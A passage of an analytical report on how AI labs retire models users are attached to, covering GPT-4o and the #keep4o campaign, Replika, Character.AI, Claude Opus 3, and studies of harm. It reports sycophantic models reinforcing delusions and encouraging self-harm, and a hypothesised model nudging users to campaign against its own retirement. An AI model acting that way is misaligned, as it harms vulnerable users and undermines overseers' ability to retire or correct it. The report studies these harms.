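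A lab could probably copy little of this for a model like GPT-4o. Verified access works when the danger is to other people and a user can prove a legitimate purpose, such as a job defending a hospital's network. With a sycophantic model, the person in danger is usually the user, and having a good job doesn't make the model safer for them. A lab could check age or ask for a clinician's support, but those are different tests from the ones Anthropic has built. Supplying results without access to the model wouldn't work either, because people who miss GPT-4o want to talk to it.

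### Replika and its earlier users

The nearest parallel to the GPT-4o case is Replika, a companion app from the company Luka in which each user creates a character who can be a friend or, for subscribers, a romantic partner. In February 2023, the characters began refusing erotic role-play without warning, although Luka had advertised the feature. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the change was unrelated to the Italian order and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards.

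Users complained that their partners had turned cold overnight. The moderators of Replika's forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources, and researchers later studied the distress in users' posts. In late March Kuyda relented and let anyone who had joined before 1 February 2023 switch back to the version of 30 January. Newer users could not switch, and Luka said it would build a separate app for romance.

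This is an existing-user clause, which lets current users continue but admits no new ones. The company needs only each account's start date, so the rule takes almost no work to run and leaves little room for dispute. Subscribers also keep what they paid for. The group can't grow, and it shrinks as people lose interest. OpenAI's paid option for GPT-4o, by contrast, was open to anyone willing to subscribe.

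The date a user joined does not show how much danger they are in. Under Luka's rule, a lonely 15-year-old who joined in January by lying about his age could get the old version back, while a contented woman of 40 who joined in March could not. Luka added no new protection to the restored version that would have distinguished between them. The rule addressed the protesters' grievance but not the Italian regulator's concern about children. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to check ages.

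Luka had also shown that a protest could undo a safety measure in under two months. Still, if the sudden change was hurting people who already relied on the app, reversing it for them may have been the kinder choice, though it would have been better to add an age check.

### Character.AI and the shrinking limit

Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, faced a similar problem and kept to its decision. By October 2025 it faced lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died or come to harm, and questions from regulators. On 29 October it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they would be limited to two hours of chat a day, and the limit would gradually fall. They would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters.

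The company cited concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly. It did not blame a particular model or a faulty filter. If open-ended chat is itself the hazard, a better filter won't remove it, so the company has to limit the chat.

The Wall Street Journal described some teenagers' tearful goodbyes to characters they had talked to for months. The company still kept to its date. Its task was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because few adults will campaign for children's right to talk to chatbots.

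A shrinking daily limit has an advantage over a plain notice period because it affects the heaviest users first. In the first week, a teenager who chats for 20 minutes a day notices nothing, but one who chats for six hours has to find something else to do for four of them while the characters are still available. OpenAI let subscribers talk to GPT-4o as much as they liked until the last day. It is unclear whether the shrinking limit reduced distress, because every teenager on the service got it and there was no group who lost access all at once to compare them with. Four weeks is also a short time to adjust for someone who has spent most evenings for a year talking to a character.

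The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation system with outside tools. Any such system will let some teenagers through and lock some adults out, and the company can't stop the teenagers it catches from moving to another companion app with fewer protections.

### Claude Opus 3

When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 to save costs, it kept the model available to all paying users of its chat product and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers loved the model, and praises its honesty, emotional sensitivity and philosophical monologues. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter after the model expressed an interest, in its retirement interview, in sharing its musings.

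The arrangement is close to the one OpenAI tried with GPT-4o, which also put an old, well-liked model behind a subscription. But Anthropic had not linked Opus 3 to harm of the kind that Altman acknowledged with GPT-4o. When Opus 3 came out, Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its makers intended. Without a known hazard, paid access mostly raises the question of who covers the cost, and a subscription is a sensible way to cover it.

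Still, warmth and emotional sensitivity are also what people say they miss in GPT-4o. Some users may come to rely emotionally on a model they love, whether or not it flatters them. Anthropic's announcement discusses cost, research, users' affection and the model's own preferences, but gives no measure of emotional reliance. A lab that keeps a model because people are fond of it should measure this reliance.

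Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. That was prudent, because a general promise would have bound it to keep supplying a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

### Keeping the weights, and letting researchers in

Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases and every model it puts to significant internal use. When it retires a model, it writes a report on how people used it and stores the report with the weights and the model's interview.

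Storing a withdrawn model is cheap because it takes up only some disk space, while serving it to the public ties up expensive computers all day. Deleting the model would therefore save little, and the lab would lose the option to use it later. A lab that keeps the model can bring it back with a better safeguard, as happened with Fable 5. It can also limit the model to certain users, study what went wrong, or publish the weights in ten years if the danger turns out to be small. Anthropic describes this as not irreversibly closing any doors.

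Preserving a model doesn't help users who miss it now, though. It can even make the loss harder to accept, since the company could switch the model back on. A lab should therefore say plainly that keeping a model is not a promise to restore it. A promise to preserve a model also lasts only as long as the company does, and stored weights can be stolen, so the lab has to guard them.

Research-only access makes more use of a stored model. Anthropic lists the loss of research on old models among the downsides of retiring them. For example, a team could test whether GPT-4o was worse than its successors for people becoming delusional. It could write a hundred long conversations for simulated users, run them through each model and have clinicians judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would put nobody at risk, and the result would be direct evidence on whether OpenAI was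 right to withdraw GPT-4o. The team would need the versions people used, so the lab has to preserve the dated versions, not just a model with the same name.

Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult. Anthropic says it will grant requests for access to Opus 3 liberally, which is fine for a model with no known hazard. For a dangerous model, the same policy would give access to anyone who can describe their ordinary chats as research. A lab could approve particular projects, end access when they finish and forbid resale. But the lab would then choose who may investigate its own mistakes, and might turn down its critics. An outside panel could make those choices more credibly.

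### Should a lab publish the weights?

Some campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, and their case is better than critics tend to admit. OpenAI has shown that it can restore a model and remove it again within six months, so a promise of access lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. Users would not depend on that choice if the weights were published. OpenAI would not have to pay to run the model, which answers the objection about cost. The archive policy that BlueBeba proposed would also not require OpenAI to reveal its training data and methods.

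They could add that people will still want the model after a refusal. People are already training imitations of GPT-4o, with no safeguards and unknown faults. Someone who wants a flattering companion can also use other open-weight models. Perhaps the real GPT-4o would add little to the harm already possible.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' claim that no other model will do. If they are right, releasing GPT-4o would expose people to its risks who aren't drawn to the substitutes. The model is probably too large for an ordinary computer, so most campaigners would use paid hosting services rather than run it at home. Those services would have as little reason to add safeguards as the ones that already resell it.

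The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that a lab can't take them back. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone could have kept running the model without the new classifier. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights and clinicians found next year that the model made a certain kind of delusion much worse, OpenAI could warn people but could not fix their copies, monitor for the problem or cut off the users most at risk.

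Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a lab has good reason to wait when nobody has measured the danger well. That does not justify waiting forever, because the delay hurts people who benefited from the model and hardly affects the lab. A lab that refuses to publish should therefore say what evidence would change its mind, and let researchers use the preserved model to look for it.

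## Who campaigns to keep a withdrawn model, and what do they ask for?

Three researchers have studied posts by people who wanted GPT-4o back, and the campaigners have run their own survey. All of this material comes from people who chose to speak up, so it is good evidence of what campaigners want but poor evidence of how many users agree with them.

### What the posts contain

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the model's first removal. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. Nearly 60% fitted none of the study's categories. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another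 had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The ratio was 2.05 for posts that explicitly described OpenAI as removing a choice or forcing a change. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief.

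This evidence is weaker than the ratios suggest. Of the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced", 16 used rights language. Of the 41 that described the lost choice more mildly, only six did, about the same rate as in posts that didn't explicitly mention the lost choice. People who complain about force may tend to talk about rights anyway, and Lai claims only an association.

The #keep4o movement's press release was less careful, stating that violating a user's agency makes that user twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show what makes people join, because every post in it already carried the campaign's hashtag.

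Wu studied 61,846 original posts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them by the reasons and demands they contained. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two reasons. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equal replacement, 25% wider social values, and 11% personal support or a history of working together.

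To check the sorting, Wu had five AI models and one person classify the same 200 posts by reason. For the six main reasons, agreement between the person and the majority of the models was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands in this way.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the categories are defined. In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file analysing what appears to be the same collection. It counts 2,551 posts saying that replacements had failed, whereas Wu counts 6,448. A trusted relationship is the most common reason in both analyses, so that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

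Reactions may also differ between languages. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The sample is too small to conclude much about either culture, but a lab that reads only English posts could badly misjudge the reaction elsewhere.

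Attachment is prominent in all three studies, but that doesn't show that the model harmed the people who wrote the posts, because someone can miss a chatbot a great deal and still sleep well and see their friends.

### The campaigners' own survey

By May 2026 the campaigners' survey had 645 respondents. Three quarters said their human connections had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o. Of the respondents with disabilities or other conditions who had tried to find an alternative, 95% said other models could not replace it. The case file also compares the model's effect on mental health with that of antidepressants.

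This comparison doesn't hold up. Trials of antidepressants compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo. The survey asked GPT-4o's supporters to rate their lives before, during and after stable access, and had no comparison group. Some of the results are also suspiciously unanimous. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs, and according to the press release, none reported a therapist with a negative view of their use of GPT-4o. The survey probably reached few people who had tried GPT-4o and disliked it, or who moved to another model without trouble.

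### Which demands can a lab meet?

About 27,600 of the posts in Wu's collection made a demand, and many made more than one. A lab could agree to several of these demands without bringing the hazard back.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Would meeting it restore the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% | No |
| Restore or keep access | 42% | Yes |
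| Stop rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% | Yes, if the changes are safeguards |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% | Only if they can choose the dangerous one |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% | No |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% | Depends on the right |
| Give fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 12% | For a limited time, or if the replacement has the same fault |
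| Preserve the model or release its weights | 4% | Preservation no, release yes |
| Compensate users | 1% | No |

The most common demand is one of the easiest to meet. A lab can meet it by announcing a date, giving its real reasons and avoiding assurances that it may not keep. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4o without keeping the model available any longer.

Giving users extra time to switch models prolongs their exposure to the withdrawn one, but the lab can decide for how long. A novelist halfway through a book with GPT-4o could finish a draft and test other models in two months. Someone who talks to it every night for comfort may be no readier to lose it after two months.

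A lab can most easily provide a working substitute when users can name what is missing. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about the planned loss of a ChatGPT voice mode, a user asked for accurate transcription, a plain speaking style and support for custom actions, all of which engineers can build. It is harder to know what to build for someone who says that the new model isn't Rui, and part of what that person misses may be the flattery. Help with moving to another model would also leave many campaigners unsatisfied. Only about 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, which suggests that most campaigners were contesting the replacement itself.

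Some campaigners ask for permanent access, which would bring the hazard back in full. The petition *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* asks for a setting that would let paying customers use the model indefinitely. The campaigners' case file proposes something similar, with an additional fee, a daily limit on use and a promise that OpenAI would never change the model. The suggested basic limit is 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 37,000 English words, the length of a short novel, every day. These terms would help control OpenAI's costs but do little about harm, because the limit would hardly restrain a heavy user and freezing the model would stop OpenAI from correcting its faults.

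Few posts in Wu's collection asked for the model's weights to be published or for the model to be preserved long term, but the collection ends in March 2026, and campaigners have since emphasized both requests more. Of the two, only publishing the weights would bring back the hazard, and nobody could undo the publication.

### Who the campaign leaves out

A few people write many of the campaign posts a lab reads. In Lai's study, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection wrote about ten posts each on average. The lowest press estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in early 2026 was about 100,000, so the great majority of users probably never posted under the hashtag.

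Campaigners have collected more than 1,300 testimonies about how GPT-4o improved people's lives. The collection could look the same whether the model had seriously harmed nobody or a thousand people, because the people with the most important evidence against a model may not give it. Someone who died cannot post, and someone with a delusion that the model encouraged may regard it as a discovery and sign the petition. Someone who has recovered from such a delusion may not want to tell strangers about it.

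Lawsuits and news reports are also a biased sample, but they overrepresent harm. Someone whose chatbot helped them through a divorce has no reason to sue over it, and some people who benefited may stay silent because they are embarrassed to have confided in a machine. A lab therefore can't determine the balance of benefit and harm by comparing signatures with lawsuits, and needs to hear from users who joined neither side.

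Campaign organisers also influence what supporters say. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition about one of ChatGPT's voice modes, tells supporters not to centre their messages on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or an only companion. It also discourages them from saying they cannot cope without a voice or threatening self-harm. The petition explains that such messages could turn a discussion about a product into one about safety, because OpenAI has expressed concern about unhealthy emotional reliance. It suggests writing about work, accessibility and subscriptions instead.

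This advice is sensible for a campaign, and the organiser does ask people to be truthful about whether they would cancel. But it filters out the information a lab most needs to judge how much users rely on a model. A year earlier, the forum post *VERY URGENT APPEAL to OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2025) warned that removing the same voice mode could cost lives. If labs dismiss users whenever they admit attachment, users will learn to hide it. A confidential survey would probably get franker answers than a public petition.

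### What users know and a lab may not

Campaigners can reply that a lab's figures are also incomplete. Wu argues that companies know how a model runs, while users know what it does in their own lives and jobs. A benchmark may show that a new model is better on average without showing that it is worse for some people.

Disability is the clearest example of a need that usage figures can hide. *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface* is a petition from a user who says they rely on ChatGPT's older voice mode when they are too weak to type. The newer interface cut them off and did not show what they had said. This person would appear in OpenAI's usage figures as one of the few users who still preferred an old feature. The petition had only 98 signatures, but the problem is real however many people signed, and OpenAI could check it in an afternoon by testing the new interface with people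 who speak slowly.

The campaigners' survey can't show how many disabled people benefited from GPT-4o, but 65% of its disabled respondents called the model a significant or essential aid. Those respondents could tell a lab which tasks became harder after the model was withdrawn. The lab could then test newer models on those tasks and fix any problems it finds.

Users' reports about a model are most useful when others can check them. A complaint that "the new model forgets my instructions after ten minutes" is easier to test than a claim that "GPT-4o made me a better judge of people." If a model flatters its users, many of them will make claims of the second kind.

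### Did the model help to write its own defence?

Drug companies have funded patient groups that campaigned for their products. Chatbot users can also have the product itself help write their appeals, and some evidently do. *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a post that defends the model's habit of praising users as "a calibrated reaction". The post ends by offering to write an edgier version, so someone apparently pasted in ChatGPT's answer without removing the offer. Another user asked for an end to the ChatGPT-generated posts.

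Other evidence that models wrote campaign material is weaker. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) gives a second-hand report that OpenAI employees received threatening messages about the model, many of which seemed AI-generated. Wu cites an academic paper that argues against retiring models and lists "Chen Ying Claude" as an author, a name that suggests an AI. Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, while Lai kept automated accounts in the sample. Nobody has measured how much of the campaign's material came from a model.

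A model may also influence what its users think before they write anything. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. Suppose a woman types, "They're deleting you on Friday. That's wrong, isn't it?" A sycophantic model agrees, praises her loyalty and offers to draft a letter to OpenAI, which leaves her surer of her view. The model might agree just as readily with someone who was glad to see it go, but that person is less likely to ask.

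Researchers could test this by asking GPT-4o and a newer model sad, neutral and hostile questions about model retirement, and counting how often each model encourages the user to protest. They have until January 2027, when OpenAI removes the last GPT-4o snapshots from the API.

A lab should not dismiss an appeal because a chatbot drafted it. Someone who finds typing painful may have good reason to use one, and can still mean every word. But AI makes long, eloquent messages easy to produce, so a lab should count the people who write rather than the messages, and shouldn't take polish as a sign of strong feeling. It should give full weight to reports it can check, but less to praise for the model's effect on the writer's judgement or happiness, because the model may have helped to form that opinion.

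If people still held the same view long after losing the model, that would be some evidence that the view was their own. The campaign for GPT-4o has lasted since February, but some campaigners still use the model, so the campaign's persistence is weaker evidence. 量子位 reports that BlueBeba, who proposed the archive policy, held a live video session with GPT-4o in October.

### Does one concession invite the next campaign?

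OpenAI has twice tried to retire Standard Voice, ChatGPT's older voice mode, which turns the user's speech into text, has a language model write a reply and reads it aloud. OpenAI first planned to remove it on 9 September 2025, a month after bringing back GPT-4o, but kept it after users protested. According to *Please don't retire standard voice*, a forum thread, the company said Standard Voice would remain available for now while it addressed users' concerns.

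The petition *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode All 9 Original Voices Permanent* credited the backlash with the reprieve. It said that "pausing is not enough" and asked for a permanent commitment.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice and a newer mode, Advanced, on 11 December. It gave no safety reason. According to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, the company said that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses the latest mode, GPT-Live.

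New petitions soon drew thousands of signatures, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026). One user who had campaigned in 2025 told the site that they felt lucky OpenAI had reversed its decision. The person who wrote one of the new petitions had also founded a Reddit community for the voice mode, with more than 1,100 members. Another supporter wrote that one of the voices sounded like his late brother and that losing it felt like losing him again. People can evidently grieve for a feature its maker has not called dangerous, so grief alone is not evidence of a hazard.

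The first concession probably helped the second campaign, since it gave people an example of success and more than a year to organise. But it may not have caused the campaign, since Replika's users protested in 2023 without any such victory. Refusing does not necessarily end a campaign either, as the GPT-4o campaign has continued for months after OpenAI refused it.

Campaigners can also use one company's concession as an argument against another. The #Keep4o Community's case file gives Anthropic's continued supply of Claude Opus 3 as one of its reasons why OpenAI should restore GPT-4o, although Anthropic had not linked Opus 3 to any comparable harm. A lab that keeps an old model should therefore explain why it is safe enough to keep, so that others can judge whether the same reason applies to other models.

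OpenAI made a mistake when it extended Standard Voice "for now" without saying what would have to change before it could retire it. Users now complain that GPT-Live remembers little and can't read earlier messages in a chat. If OpenAI had listed in 2025 the features a replacement needed, anyone could have checked in 2026 whether GPT-Live had them. OpenAI has set such a condition for live video and screen sharing, which will keep using Advanced voice until GPT-Live can handle them.

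## How can a lab tell whether the model does more harm than its removal?

Testimonies and lawsuits describe individual people, but a lab has to decide for all of a model's users. It needs to estimate how much harm the old model does, how much its replacement would do to the same people, how much the removal itself would do, and which benefits users would lose.

If GPT-4o worsened the delusions of 1,000 people in a year, removing it would help only if fewer of them came to harm with whatever they used next. That might be a newer model in ChatGPT, a companion app or a home-made copy. Similarly, a lost benefit counts only if the replacement can't supply it, so someone who used GPT-4o to plan meals loses very little.

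### How many users are in danger?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

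These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were probably unwell before they opened the app, and it may have helped some of them. The figures also combine all of ChatGPT's models, at a time when GPT-5 was the default. They show how many people a bad model could hurt, but not whether GPT-4o was one. A lab also can't multiply a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one, because the same person may be counted every week.

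### Is the replacement safer?

Clinicians found that in difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

These are relative reductions, so they show the direction of the change but not how many bad answers it prevents. A fall from 50% to 30% and a fall from 5% to 3% are both 40% reductions, but the first prevents ten times as many bad answers. OpenAI also chose the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so even the absolute rates would not apply to ordinary use.

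The version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 did much worse than the October version on tests of mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 27% of the August version's answers passed a hard new test on delusions, psychosis and mania, compared with 93% for the October version. On emotional reliance, the pass rate rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI did not have these tests when it first removed GPT-4o, so it moved users to a model whose safety in such conversations it had not properly measured. It published no scores for GPT-4o on these tests.

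Independent researchers have found a similar difference between the two models. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants graded every reply for flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately with one another.

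Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models through the API, where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did in ChatGPT. It pointed users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as it did through the API. OpenAI's router, which works only in ChatGPT, may explain part of the gap. If users respond to the withdrawal by moving to an outside service that still offers GPT-4o, they may get a more dangerous product than the one OpenAI withdrew.

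The most realistic test, in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses chat histories from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to a certain message and wrote the next reply, which another AI judged. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later model. GPT-4o helped or encouraged users to harm themselves or others in 6.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.4.

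These percentages don't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers picked passages in which a chatbot had already behaved badly. That chatbot was usually GPT-4o, so the selection probably makes GPT-4o look worse relative to other models. Still, the gap is large, and it is in the same direction as the results from OpenAI's clinicians and the Princeton team led by Kirgis.

A user who leaves OpenAI altogether may not be safer. In the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-linked behaviour in 64.1% of cases, and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. Companion apps can be dangerous too. Scientific American describes a post in which a user asked an early version of Replika whether to cut themselves with a razor, and it said they should.

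### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Campaigners often say that GPT-4o's successors are cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each answered every script five times, producing 2,100 replies, and an AI judge scored each reply out of ten.

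| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score were small enough to be chance, but the other two were not. GPT-5-mini, the replacement, was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice it should have left to a doctor. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

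The study can't settle the argument about empathy. The company that ran it also owns the scoring software, and nobody has yet checked the software's scores against those of human clinicians. The software gave every model almost nine out of ten, so it may also miss differences in tone that users notice. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than the one most subscribers moved to. Still, the results give a lab reason to check a replacement for new faults as well as old ones.

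### How much harm does removal do?

The most detailed evidence comes from Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Before the change, 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13%) contained phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone". Afterwards, 63 of 9,721 did (0.65%). Posts became more negative for nearly a month.

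The study shows that a sudden change can distress people, but the share of posts doesn't measure how many users were seriously harmed. Even if a different person wrote each of those 63 posts, they would be under 2% of the 3,784 people who posted. Forum members are also probably more attached to the model than other users, and a sad post is much less serious than a suicide attempt.

Removing GPT-4o may also have hurt the average user less than Replika's change to its characters did. Replika's characters stayed in the app but rejected their users' advances, whereas ChatGPT offered another friendly model. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a comparison of the two events, in which Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of total loss. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote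 about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. So removal probably does the most harm to the people who rely most on the model, who may also be the people the model endangers most.

People who lose a whole companion app react in very different ways. Banks asked 58 users of Soulmate, an AI companion app, open-ended questions around the time its developer shut it down in September 2023. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few people were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught. Most coped by saving their companion's personality and recreating it on another platform. That may relieve grief, but if the old companion encouraged delusions, the new one may too.

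A company can reduce users' distress over an update by letting them return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Among those who imagined their companion turning cold, mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale without an offer to restore the original, and 39 with one. If the original model is dangerous, though, restoring it also brings back the hazard.

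All these reactions followed changes that companies handled badly or barely handled. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) says that no platform has deliberately designed how a user's relationship with a chatbot should end. A well-planned removal might therefore do less harm than these studies suggest.

Nobody seems to have counted suicide attempts or hospital admissions after a lab removed a model. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports that Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who talks to a GPT-4o persona named Jayce, thought some users might kill themselves. This is one attached user's prediction, but a lab that removes a model should check whether it comes true.

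### What benefits do users lose?

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, the relief came back each day but did not build up. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

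Some benefits may be much larger. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. If a similar share of GPT-4o's users would be in danger without that model, removing it could be a disaster. But the 3% comes from users' own accounts of a different product, and the study did not test whether another chatbot would have helped as much.

Longer use looks less encouraging. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and also looked at posts by similar people. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers tried to separate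 the app's effect from other causes, but people may start using a companion when their lives are getting worse.

A friendly chatbot may also be especially useful to some groups. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune (2026) that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people could use GPT-4o to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. A lab could test whether its newer models work as well for these purposes. A lab needs to compare GPT-4o's benefits with those of its successors, and none of these studies did so.

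### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people use an old model. "Serious harm" here means something like a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission, and all the rates are invented.

- Under the old model, 0.3% of users suffer serious harm each year (h1), or 300 people.
- Under the new model, 0.1% do (h0), or 100 people.
- The removal itself seriously harms 0.1% of users once (c), or 100 people.

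Each yearly rate is the serious harm that the model causes minus the serious harm that it prevents. If the old model caused 400 suicide attempts a year and prevented 100, its rate would be 300. Smaller benefits, such as pleasure or easier work, can't be counted this way, so the lab has to weigh them separately.

After T years, removal has prevented more harm than it caused if (h1 − h0) × T is greater than c. In this example, switching to the new model prevents harm to 0.2% of users a year, and the removal itself harms 0.1% once, so removal breaks even after six months. After a year, it has prevented 200 cases of harm and caused 100. With more users, both numbers would grow in proportion, but removal would still break even after six months.

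The result depends heavily on c, the share of users seriously harmed by removal, which nobody has measured. Removal would take three months to prevent as much harm as it caused if c were 0.05%, and five years if c were 1%.

The result also changes if users move to other services. Suppose a fifth of them move to an outside service with fewer safeguards, where 0.6% of users suffer serious harm each year. The average rate after removal is then 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and removal takes a year to break even. If enough users moved to something worse, removal would never break even.

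Labs retire almost every model eventually, so keeping one for another year mostly postpones the harm from removal, which is c in the formula, and exposes users to the model's hazard for that year. The formula leaves this out because c is counted as harm that the lab can avoid by keeping the model. Waiting makes sense if c shrinks in the meantime, for instance because people get help to prepare, but c could also grow as users become more attached.

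### What if only vulnerable users lose the model?

A lab might try to identify vulnerable users, move them to the new model and let everyone else keep the old one. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 users are vulnerable, and they suffer 250 of the 300 serious harms each year. The new model would cut their harms from 250 to 70 a year and everyone else's from 50 to 30. Of the 100 people a full removal would harm, 60 are vulnerable.

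| Total serious harms | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the old model | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Everyone loses it | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Screening that misses no vulnerable users | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Screening that misses 30% of them | 129 | 216 | 390 |

Perfect screening does best at first, because it spares the other 90,000 users the harm of removal. But if screening is imperfect, each vulnerable user it misses stays exposed to the old model. After one year, screening is better than full removal only if it misses fewer than a sixth of the vulnerable users. After two years, even perfect screening is no better than full removal, because the other users are also slightly safer with the new model. If the old model posed no extra danger to them, perfect screening would keep its advantage.

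A lab that screened users for risk of psychosis would find it difficult to miss fewer than a sixth of those at risk. It could ask about past diagnoses, but *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of people with AI-related psychosis are having their first episode, and these people would have no diagnosis to report. Users who want to keep the model also have a reason to hide their symptoms.

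The lab could catch more vulnerable users by flagging anyone with slight signs of distress, but it would then flag more people by mistake. If it caught 70% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would take the model from 7,000 people who were vulnerable and 9,000 who weren't. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with its own detection of rare mental health crises.

### Why averages can hide the people who stay

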